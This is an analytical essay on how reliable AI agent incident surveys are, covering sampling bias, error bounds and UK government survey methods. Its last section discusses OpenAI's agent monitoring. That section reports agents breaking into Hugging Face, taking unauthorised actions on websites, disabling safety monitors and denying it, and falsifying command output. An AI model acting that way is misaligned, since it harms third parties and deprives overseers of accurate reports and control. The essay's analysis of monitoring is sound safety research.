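Respondents also had to remember when the incident happened. People often recall a striking event as more recent than it was, which survey researchers call telescoping, and so report events from before the twelve-month period. This raises the figure, though probably not by much, because few companies had agents before January 2025. Token Security notes in *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), its account of a webinar held with the Alliance, that only a year earlier many organisations would have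 claimed to have few agents or none. Forgetting incidents lowers the figure. If the invitation gave the right length for the survey, respondents had about ten seconds per question, too little time to consult an incident log.

Reluctance to admit a breach also lowers the figure. The invitation promised confidentiality, but some employees will still hesitate to report a breach their employer has never made public.

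### Agents that nobody knew about

The survey's results suggest that respondents miss some incidents. While 68% were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organisation, 82% had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that the security, IT or governance team hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Because 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of all respondents were highly confident despite such a discovery.

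Simko calls this a confidence gap and treats it as evidence that companies have less control than they think. But both answers can be accurate, because confidence refers to the present and the discoveries cover a whole year. A company that first searched for agents in June, found 30 and added them to its inventory could be justifiably confident by January. Companies that search thoroughly also find more unknown agents than those that never look, so the 18% who reported no discovery may include both the best-run companies and the worst.

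The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* offers the explanation that many organisations see enough for daily operations but not enough to be sure that every agent is under control. Token's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, gave a similar account in the webinar. He said that security leaders first answer "yes" when asked whether they can see their agents, but qualify the answer as the conversation goes on. They may know about official deployments but not about coding agents on employees' computers or automations that staff built. A five-minute questionnaire records only the initial "yes", without the qualifications that follow.

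A company can estimate how many agents it is missing by searching twice with independent methods. Suppose a scan of login credentials finds 60 agents, a scan of network traffic finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The second scan found half of the agents from the first, so it probably finds about half of all agents, which puts the total at around 100. The two scans together found 80, leaving about 20 unknown. The estimate will be too low if some agents are hard for both methods to find. The survey asked only whether respondents had found unknown agents, so its answers can't be used to estimate how many remain.

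Even known agents can cause incidents that nobody notices. The Cloud Security Alliance's summary of the results, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), states that 59% of organisations monitor their agents mainly at intervals, and Simko adds that only 16% monitor them continuously. If an agent exceeds its permissions between two checks, the company may never find out. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran for the software company Aembit, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish the activity of agents from that of people, which makes incidents harder to attribute.

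Poor visibility mostly makes the 65% too low. But some respondents may have counted the discovery of an unauthorised agent as an incident, which would make the figure too high. The *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), a survey by the publisher Cybersecurity Insiders with support from the security company Check Point, lists the discovery of unauthorised AI use as the most common type of AI-related incident, at 41%. The Alliance's question also covered "autonomous workflows", and respondents most often found unknown agents where staff run internal automations and scripts, so some of those agents may have been ordinary scripts with no language model.

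### Why no one reported an incident without impact

None of the roughly 272 respondents who had an incident said it had no material impact. This is surprising given the EMA survey for Cequence, in which 65% of respondents reported an incident or near miss, including 36% whose case was a near miss. At the same ratio, about 150 of the Alliance's respondents would have had no impact to report.

Simko takes the result as proof that these were actual incidents and not near misses. That may be right if respondents used "incident" only for events with consequences. The 65% would then be comparable with EMA's 29% for incidents with measurable impact, and more than twice as high.

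The answer options may also have made it easy to report an impact. Respondents who had an incident chose data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%), incorrect or unintended actions in business processes (41%), financial costs (35%) and delays to services (31%). Almost any mistake by an agent would count as an incorrect or unintended action. The five shares add up to 211%, so respondents chose about two types of impact each on average. None of these figures shows how large the impact was. The absence of "no impact" answers is therefore weak evidence that the incidents were serious.

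### Why the margin of error doesn't apply

For a random sample of 418 and a result of 65%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 418) = 0.046,

or about 4.6 percentage points. The Alliance's press release doesn't claim such a margin, but readers used to election polls may assume one. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, restricts the measure to surveys in which every participant had a known, non-zero chance of selection, and so excludes opt-in online surveys. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk at the association's conference in May 2026, repeated its warning that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. Since 2015, AAPOR (2016) has allowed pollsters to publish other measures of precision for such samples if they describe the underlying model in detail and explain how they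 checked its assumptions.

Check Point's report claims a margin of error of ±3.0% for its 1,042 respondents, who came from a community of more than 600,000 security professionals. The standard formula gives the same margin for a random sample of that size. The report attributes the margin to "a stratified sampling approach". Stratifying can balance the sample by job role or company size, but it can't correct for differences within each group between people who answered and people who didn't.

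Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows what determines the error of any sample, random or not:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share of "yes" answers. The third term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having had an incident. Random sampling makes ρ zero on average, with only chance differences from zero, but opt-in sampling has no mechanism that keeps ρ close to zero.

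Suppose that the population consists of 100,000 organisations, with one respondent from each of 418. Then f is 0.00418 and the square root is 15.4. If the true share is 65%, σ is 0.48, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of

0.01 × 15.4 × 0.48 = 0.074,

or about 7 percentage points. By the same formula, a reported 65% would correspond to a true share of about 57%. A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but in this example it means that 47 in every 10,000 affected organisations responded, compared with 34 in every 10,000 of the others. The 418 responses would then be about as accurate as a random sample of 42.

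The ratio of these response rates is easier to judge than a correlation, and the calculation doesn't require the size of the population.

| Response rate of affected organisations compared with others | True share if the survey reports 65% |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 79% |
| The same | 65% |
| 1.4 times as high | 57% |
| Twice as high | 48% |
| Three times as high | 38% |

Nobody knows the actual ratio for this survey. A ratio of two would produce an error almost four times the nominal margin, and a ratio that high would not be surprising for a voluntary survey that announces its topic in advance.

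A larger sample drawn in the same way wouldn't solve the problem. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys of vaccine uptake in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, was less accurate than the smaller one, which had a median sample of 2,700 and was designed to be representative.

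Weighting the answers by company size or industry can help, but only if the groups the survey missed resemble those it reached. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, notes that the models behind such weights assume that everyone had some chance of taking part, which isn't true of people who would never join an opt-in panel. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared several kinds of survey on 50 measures with known benchmarks and found that samples from opt-in panels were the least accurate.

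Meng's identity covers only errors that come from who is in the sample, and it assumes that respondents answer correctly. *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises its use on surveys for this reason. In the Alliance's survey, any mistakes respondents made about dates, incidents in other departments or undetected agents would come on top of any selection error.

### Respondents who cannot confirm an incident

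The Check Point survey let respondents report uncertainty. Of those surveyed, 54% had confirmed an AI-related incident (27% minor, 19% moderate and 8% severe) and 22% knew of no incident. The remaining 24% suspected one but could not confirm it "due to lack of visibility", according to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*.

The economist Charles Manski developed a method for handling missing answers, which Srivastava and Sah propose using on incident databases. The analyst calculates the result under the two most extreme assumptions about those answers. Here, the true share of respondents who had an incident is 54% if none of the 24% had one and 78% if all of them did. Without further information, any figure in between is possible, and more respondents would not narrow the range.

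Check Point's report also adds the two shares and gives 78% as the share with "confirmed or suspected" incidents. This is the upper limit of the range, and the lower limit of 54% fits the answers equally well. Both limits cover AI-related incidents of all kinds, including phishing messages that attackers wrote with AI, so neither is a rate for agents alone.

The range also assumes that the 22% with no known incident really had none. That is doubtful, because only 5% of respondents had full visibility into the AI tools their organisation uses. If we also treat the 22% as unknown, the range becomes 54% to 100%. If we apply the same method to organisations that didn't respond, in the example with 100,000 organisations, the Alliance's survey would establish only that between 0.3% and 99.9% had an incident. Any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about the organisations that didn't answer.

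Investigating a sample of the unsure respondents could narrow the range much more cheaply than a larger survey. Suppose Check Point had picked 50 of its roughly 250 unsure respondents at random and paid for a forensic check of their systems. If 20 of the 50 turned out to have had an incident, the estimated share of all respondents with an incident would be about 64%, with a 95% range of roughly 60% to 67%.

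### What such a survey can establish

Companies that pay for these surveys can reasonably argue that no other evidence is available as quickly. The Alliance asked its questions in January and published the answers in April. According to IT Brew, the annual breach report that the telecoms company Verizon published in May 2026 covered November 2024 to November 2025. Verizon examined more than 31,000 incidents, but the oldest were 18 months old by publication. A survey can also capture incidents that companies never disclosed. Simko adds that boards tend to hear about a security risk only years after technical staff have understood it, when fixing it has become expensive. This is a good argument for taking precautions before reliable rates exist, but it doesn't make the 65% figure more reliable.

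An AAPOR task force accepted that opt-in panels can be an appropriate choice when a study doesn't need precise population figures, according to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*. The Alliance's survey is good evidence that agent incidents occur at many organisations, because about 272 professionals reported one and nearly all of them are unlikely to be mistaken. The survey is more reliable on company practices than on incidents. A security manager can know whether the company has a formal process for retiring agents without having to detect an incident or work out when it happened. The 21% figure for retirement processes is therefore open to fewer errors than the 65% figure for incidents, although the selection of respondents affects both.

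Repeated surveys could also show a trend if the questions and recruitment stayed the same, because a constant bias affects the level more than the change. The surveys that the Cloud Security Alliance ran for Zenity and Token, with results of 47% and 65%, don't meet that condition. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 7 points between two random samples of these sizes, so most of the 18-point gap must have another cause, which may not be an increase in incidents.

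## How earlier cybercrime surveys went wrong and what government surveys do differently

Surveys of cybercrime had similar problems long before companies used AI agents. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, examined surveys that estimate how much money people lose to identity theft, phishing and other online crime. Estimates from different sources, published within two years of each other, ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. Florêncio and Herley concluded that such surveys deserved no trust at all.

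### Losses concentrated in a few victims

A few victims account for most of the money lost to cybercrime. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, the median loss was $200 but the mean was $857. Even a representative sample gives a poor estimate of such losses, because it contains very few of these victims. If a survey reaches 1,000 people and 2% of them are victims, the estimate depends on 20 answers. If losses among those 20 are as concentrated as wealth is in the United States, about half of the estimate comes from one person.

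Scaling up to the population then magnifies any mistake. When 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, each reported dollar adds $200,000 to the total, so one unverified claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion. In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rejected two of about 5,000 responses, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have raised the estimate from $15.6 billion to about $53 billion. Florêncio and Herley list the FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 as $47 billion and $54 billion, so the inflated total would have looked normal.

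Errors in reported losses don't cancel out either. Because a loss can't be negative, someone who lost $500 can understate it by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. If that person reports $5,000, nine other victims who each lost $500 would have to report nothing to bring the average back to $500. Florêncio and Herley infer that the bias is always upward. That goes slightly too far, since victims who forget their losses pull the average down, but the errors large enough to ruin an estimate are overstatements.

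Most surveys about AI agents avoid this problem by asking only whether an incident happened. One false answer among 418 respondents changes the result by about a quarter of a percentage point. The problem would return if surveys asked what incidents cost or how many a company had, which is needed to calculate a rate per agent run. A company with thousands of agents could report more incidents than all other respondents combined.

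### False reports of rare events

Yes-or-no questions become unreliable when the event is rare. Suppose that 1% of companies had a type of incident and 80% of them report it, while 3% of the other companies report one by mistake, perhaps because they misread the question. In a survey of 10,000 companies, 80 of the 100 affected companies would answer yes, and so would 297 of the 9,900 unaffected ones. The survey's estimate would be 3.8%, nearly four times the true share, and 79% of the yes answers would be false.

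Under-reporting has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. Which error is larger depends on how common the event is. The table keeps the same two error rates and varies only the true share of respondents who experienced the event.

| True share of companies affected | Share the survey reports | Share of "yes" answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 42% |
| 13% | 13% | 20% |
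| 50% | 42% | 4% |
| 65% | 53% | 2% |

With these error rates, the survey overstates how common an incident is if it affects fewer than 13% of companies, and understates it if it affects more. The headline figures for agent incidents, from 18% to 98%, would therefore be too low. But a vague question can produce many more false reports. If 20% of unaffected companies said yes, the survey would overstate the frequency of any incident that affects fewer than 50% of companies.

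A pollster who knows both error rates can recover the true share with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f).

Here s is the proportion of affected companies that say yes, and f is the proportion of unaffected companies that say yes by mistake. In the example, (0.0377 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) gives the correct rate of 1%.

Pollsters rarely know f, and for rare events the estimate depends almost entirely on it. For the same reported share of 3.77%, the formula gives 3.5% if f is 1%, 2.3% if f is 2%, and a negative number if f is 4%. Even if f is known to be exactly 3%, a random sample of 400 companies gives a 95% range of zero to about 3.4%. For common events, s matters more. If f is 3%, a reported share of 65% corresponds to a true share of about 81% when s is 80% and about 93% when s is 70%.

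Florêncio and Herley argue that if an event is rarer than false answers, no survey can measure it, however large. This is true when the rate of false answers is unknown, because adding respondents only makes the wrong figure more precise. A pollster could estimate that rate by checking some answers against other evidence, such as companies' incident logs, much as researchers review patient records to find harm that hospitals did not report.

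Selective response also inflates estimates more when the event is rare. If 1% of companies are affected and victims are five times as likely to respond as other companies, the survey will report 4.8%, almost five times the true rate. For an event that affects 65% of companies, the result can't rise above 100%, however much more likely victims are to respond. Florêncio and Herley suspect this kind of bias in Gartner's phishing survey, which found ten times as many victims as estimates that didn't rely on surveys.

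### How the UK government surveys businesses

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office publish an annual survey that avoids several of these problems. For the latest edition, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses, along with charities and educational institutions, between August and December 2025. From 2012 to 2015, the government published a different survey, which used a self-selected online sample that leaned towards large companies. DSIT considers the methods too different to compare that survey's results with the current ones.

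Ipsos now draws businesses at random from a commercial database that covers all sectors. According to DSIT's technical report, interviewers called each business at least seven times unless it gave an interview, refused or was found to be ineligible. They asked for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security. The survey also treats a company with several sites as one business, whereas in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey several colleagues could have reported the same incident.

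Only 7% of the 29,240 randomly selected business records that Ipsos used led to an interview, or 13% after an adjustment for unusable numbers and ineligible businesses. The adjusted rate was 27% in the last edition before the pandemic. With so few businesses taking part, selection bias is still possible. A reported share of 43% would mean a true share of 35% if affected businesses were 1.4 times as likely as others to take part, or 52% if they were only 0.7 times as likely. DSIT thinks that businesses with serious incidents may be more reluctant to take part, though it has no direct evidence of this.

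DSIT replies that a low response rate only creates the potential for bias, and that earlier research, mainly on consumers, often found little correlation between response rates and bias. The reasons for non-response are also somewhat reassuring. Ipsos recorded 5,498 refusals, but in about 19,800 cases it couldn't reach a suitable person or the call failed for reasons such as a bad line, and most of those businesses probably weren't avoiding the topic.

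Ipsos then weights the answers so that the sample matches the business population by size, sector and region. Large businesses, which Ipsos deliberately oversamples, fall from 7% of the sample to 1% of the weighted results, while businesses with one to nine employees rise from 55% to 81%. Weighting makes the results less precise. For all businesses, the 2,112 interviews provide only as much information as a simple random sample of 1,376, which gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points for a result near 50%. The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's review *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) praised the survey as clear and insightful but asked DSIT to state such margins more plainly.

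The survey also checks extreme answers. During the interview, software flags unusually high or low costs for the interviewer to confirm. Researchers later picked out five suspicious values and listened to the recordings. They changed one business's answer to "don't know" because they couldn't validate it, and raised several of another business's answers because the recording showed that it had suffered an extremely costly attack. Researchers also held 44 hour-long interviews with participating organisations about how they deal with cyber security, but these were not an audit of the survey answers.

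DSIT has stopped publishing average costs, partly because a few organisations can dominate them, and publishes percentiles instead. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. DSIT calls these costs "perceived" because respondents estimate them and nobody audits them. It advises against using the survey to estimate costs for the whole economy.

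DSIT still publishes an average for the number of crimes. Businesses that were victims of cybercrime experienced 19 crimes on average, but the median was three. DSIT uses the average to estimate that UK businesses suffered 5.19 million cybercrimes in a year. The average is more than six times the median. For US wealth it is about four times, and Florêncio and Herley consider the samples needed for a reliable estimate infeasibly large when the ratio is higher than that. The published shares by business size imply that about 510 of the businesses interviewed were victims. If all respondents had equal weight, a single answer of 9,999, the highest number that several questions now accept, would roughly double the average. A survey that asked companies to count their agent incidents would be just as vulnerable to a single large answer.

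### Comparing the official results with vendor surveys

In the official survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past 12 months. The share was 42% for businesses with fewer than ten employees, 46% for those with 10 to 49, 65% for those with 50 to 249, and 69% for larger ones. Vendors mostly survey large companies, so their figures would be higher than the official average even if they asked the same questions and recruited respondents the same way.

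The 43% also includes attacks that failed. The question covers events "even if they ended up having no impact", and a fraudulent email counts even if nobody responded to it. Phishing affected 38% of businesses, and about half of the businesses with any breach or attack had experienced only phishing. Applying stricter definitions to the same interviews gives much lower figures.

| What counts | Share of all UK businesses |
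|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, including failed attempts | 43% |
| At least one cybercrime under official counting rules | 19% |
| A breach or attack with a negative outcome, such as lost data or money | About 8% |
| At least one cybercrime other than phishing | 3% |

Publishers of agent surveys have a similar choice of threshold and tend to lead with the broadest one, as Cequence did with its 65%.

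The latest edition added two questions about whether a business uses AI and whether it has security practices to manage the risks. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, and 24% of those had such practices. Its list of breaches and attacks doesn't mention AI or agents, so it provides no official figure for incidents involving them to compare with the vendors' figures.

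It does help show how widely the vendors' figures apply. ServiceNow's poll of UK security leaders found that 88% of firms had an agent-related security incident in a year. Only 31% of UK businesses said they were even considering AI in late 2025, so the 88% can't be true of UK businesses in general unless many of them used AI without their respondents knowing, or many incidents involved other companies' agents. ServiceNow polled a much narrower group, in which 89% of firms had at least 100 agents.

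Company size alone doesn't explain the gap. In the official survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack of any kind, with a margin of error of at least seven points because Ipsos interviewed just 155 of them. ServiceNow's figure is 19 points higher, even though it covers only agent incidents. Some of the difference probably comes from who chose to answer and how many agents their firms ran. ServiceNow may also have asked about a later period, when firms were using more agents.

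The definitions also overlap less than they seem to. If an agent deletes a database by mistake, a firm could report an agent incident to ServiceNow and truthfully tell Ipsos that it had no breach or attack. The closest item on the official list is unauthorised access to files or networks by staff, "even if accidental", which 1% of all businesses and 6% of large ones reported. A respondent might include an agent that opened files with an employee's credentials, but only if they thought of the agent as staff. So the official results don't set an upper limit on agent incidents.

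Only about 1% of businesses said yes to this item, so the rate of mistaken reports can't be much above 1%. That makes this figure more reliable than the 3% in the earlier example, but most of the reports could still be mistaken. Ransomware also affected about 1% of businesses, and the latest edition added a check to confirm that respondents who reported a very low ransom demand had experienced ransomware at all.

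### What random sampling can't correct

A business can report only the breaches it has noticed, and DSIT warns that its figures may be too low for this reason. Only 32% of businesses used specific tools for security monitoring in the past year, and 30% monitored user activity. Breaches were reported by 42% of the smallest businesses and 69% of the largest, and DSIT suggests that this may be partly because small businesses are worse at identifying them. If both groups were really breached at the same rate, the smallest businesses would need to miss only about 39% of the cases a large business would have noticed to produce this gap. The survey can't separate this explanation from a real difference in risk.

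The person most responsible for a business's cyber security may also lack basic information. When Ipsos asked these people whether their business was insured against cyber attacks, respondents at 22% of businesses did not know. Someone who doesn't know that may well not know what an agent did with a colleague's files.

Security specialists quoted in *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) argue that resilience has declined even though the headline figure is stable, and they point to the growing role of AI in attacks. The share of businesses affected could stay at 43% even if each of them faced more attacks. However, the frequency reported by affected businesses didn't change significantly either, with 29% experiencing a breach or attack at least once a week. The highest answer option was "several times a day", so the survey would miss an increase from ten attacks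 a day to a hundred. It also has no question about whether attackers used AI.

DSIT could add a question about agents, but a random sample of all businesses contains few that use them. The *AI Cyber Security Survey Technical Report* describes another UK government survey, for which researchers bought 21,000 records from the database that Ipsos uses. They had to screen businesses during recruitment because the database couldn't show which ones were relevant. If 5% of UK businesses used agents, 2,112 interviews would include about 106 such businesses, and the margin of error for their incident rate would be almost ten percentage points. A serious incident that affected 1% of those businesses would appear in about one interview.

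## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents: no top-severity alert in March 2026, and what was found later

An AI developer can count both its agents' runs and the alerts they trigger, so it can publish the rate per run that the surveys lack. OpenAI did this in March 2026 in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Misalignment means pursuing goals, or using means, that a model's users or developers did not intend. The figures covered five months and tens of millions of runs by coding agents that OpenAI staff used. Another language model monitored over 99.9% of this activity, including the agents' actions and written reasoning. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from deliberate testing, and none of the highest severity. It also flagged every case that employees had reported independently.

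Four months later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unintended activity by its agents. Either the monitor had been missing severe incidents, or the March figures didn't apply to the systems that later failed.

### What zero top-severity alerts rule out

"Tens of millions" is not an exact number, so a cautious calculation uses n = 10 million. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 3 in 10 million, or higher if the monitor misses some incidents. The table also shows how many incidents a billion further runs could produce at each bound.

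| Share of severe incidents the monitor detects | Upper bound on the rate | Incidents to expect in a billion runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| Half | 6 in 10 million | 600 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |

At 10 million runs every five months, OpenAI's staff would need about 40 years to reach a billion runs, but the users of a popular coding agent could reach it much sooner. The table shows upper bounds, not forecasts, and a true rate of zero would fit the March record just as well.

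The bound applies only to monitored runs. According to OpenAI, the remaining activity, under 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups. Even a gap that small can matter when the events are rare. In 10 million runs, 0.1% is 10,000. If one in 1,000 of those had a severe incident, there would be ten incidents, more than three times as many as the bound allows for all the monitored runs together. The unmonitored runs may also be more likely to fail in unusual ways because most of their setups were unusual.

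The absence of top-severity alerts does not mean that agents always stayed within their scope. OpenAI had seen them work around restrictions to finish users' tasks, and it rated those cases below the top of its severity scale. With 10 million runs, 1,000 moderate alerts come to one per 10,000 runs. If half of the alerts came from tests, the rate in ordinary work would be one per 20,000. Both rates can include false alarms and several alerts from the same run.

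### Why agreement with employees' reports is weak evidence

The bound depends more on the monitor's detection probability than on the exact number of runs. The only check on that probability in these figures is the monitor's agreement with employees. Even perfect agreement in ten cases would show only that the monitor catches at least 74% of similar cases, with 95% confidence.

But the incidents employees report are probably easier to detect than the rest. People notice a deleted file or a message sent to the wrong colleague, and a monitor will probably detect it too. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents, 20 conspicuous and 80 hidden. Employees report ten of the conspicuous ones, while the monitor flags all 20 of them and none of the hidden ones. The monitor has then flagged every incident that employees reported but missed 80% of all incidents.

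Employees also rely partly on what agents tell them. In one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it hadn't. A programmer who believed this would have had nothing to report. If the monitor gave no case its highest rating, none of the cases that employees reported had that rating. The agreement is therefore evidence about lesser incidents, and an agent may be more likely to conceal a severe one.

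Planting incidents is a better way to measure detection, and OpenAI may already have some of the data. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests, but calculating the detection rate also requires the number of tests that triggered no alert. If staff had run 500 tests and the monitor had flagged 400, its estimated detection probability for that kind of behaviour would be about 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 76% to 83%.

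### What came to light between July and November

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work unsupervised for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows each run from start to finish, and then restored limited access. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on an internal chat service but published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI soon withdrew them, but six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited the work. OpenAI did not say how many unwanted actions or runs there were.

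On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

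If "tens of thousands" means anything from 10,000 to 100,000, between 0.7% and 7% of the agents took part in the attack. The count of 700 is approximate. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, and its investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

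Outsiders found further cases in September. Researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts by agents on a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks without disclosing them. Two days later, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) covered more sites where agents had taken unauthorised actions. These agents seemed to be OpenAI's, but the researchers were less certain of that than of the activity itself.

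In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine bypassed restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the incident in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to that portal. Agent activity on several other Australian government sites involved only public information.

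By then, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of records for similar activity. AI systems searched the records for possible cases, and human investigators examined the evidence. The computing cost more than $500,000 a day. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke into anything, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case it has identified so far, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

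Axios reported that OpenAI was investigating tens of thousands of episodes, a much larger figure. That count includes test runs, and most of the episodes caused no known harm. It may also cover much of the same activity as the notifications, because one organisation can account for many episodes. The German wiki alone had 17,000 posts. Neither figure comes with the total number of runs, so we can't calculate a rate from either.

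In October, OpenAI reported problems with its monitoring of internal coding, the same kind of work it had counted in March. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts. On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor and denied having done so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI did not rate either incident among its most severe. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

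California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 incidents. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the state claims that most of the intrusions OpenAI notified organisations about had never become public, and that some of them exposed employees' personal data. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that all large AI developers face these risks. The alleged 80 incidents neither confirm nor contradict the count of more than 100 notifications, because that count is of organisations, not incidents.

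### Changed conditions or missed incidents

The March count may have been correct for internal coding, with the later failures coming from training, evaluation and newer models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this explanation. OpenAI did not use its coding monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack, and the agents in those evaluations had fewer safeguards than its public products. A research model was responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI did not begin the training runs that produced it and similar models until May and June. Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

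The tasks were unusual too. The 898 tasks in the hacking test included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Employees probably give coding agents far fewer impossible tasks. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

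The gap between the two records is also large enough to suggest that conditions differed. If OpenAI launched 100,000 agents in July, the 700 attackers were 0.7% of them, a rate about 23,000 times the March upper bound. Missed incidents alone could explain this difference only if the March monitor caught at most about one in 23,000 severe incidents.

That calculation treats the 700 agents as independent, although they worked together. If the whole attack counts as one incident in 100,000 runs, the rate is only about 33 times the March bound, and a monitor that caught 3% of incidents would explain the gap. This group of runs also attracted attention because it went wrong, so a fair rate for evaluations would have to include the evaluations in which nothing happened. The comparison makes it likely that conditions mattered, but it can't show how much riskier evaluations are than ordinary coding.

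There is also evidence that OpenAI's monitoring missed misbehaviour. Before restoring access to the long-running model, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and its new safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" than before. The earlier safeguards had therefore missed behaviour that staff could recognise afterwards, although those safeguards may have differed from the March monitor. The AI newsletter thezvi suggests that OpenAI may have known of this model's escapes only because the model openly reported its finished work, and that others may have gone unnoticed.

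The October cases are more relevant to the March figures because they happened in internal coding. A run in which the agent disables the monitor may appear to have no problems, or it may not be counted among the monitored runs. Either way, the count of severe alerts stays at zero whatever the agent does next. Records can be unreliable even when monitoring stays on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale.

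OpenAI's statements about coverage also differ. In March, it claimed to monitor over 99.9% of internal coding activity. In August, it described its coverage before the attack as "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. The August wording may be looser, or it may refer to a different period or set of agents. But if the monitor covered only 80% of 10 million runs, it would miss 2 million, compared with 10,000 at 99.9% coverage.

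People at OpenAI saw some of the signs but did not respond adequately. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also covers these early signs. Even a monitor that detects every incident would not have prevented this failure, because it came after detection, when someone had to recognise how serious the activity was and tell the people who could stop it.

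OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it had used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitor's ability to find this type of behaviour, so the monitor should recognise the July attack. Recognising that attack would be weak evidence of how the earlier version performed in March, or of how the current one would handle a different kind of attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could not check OpenAI's claim because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

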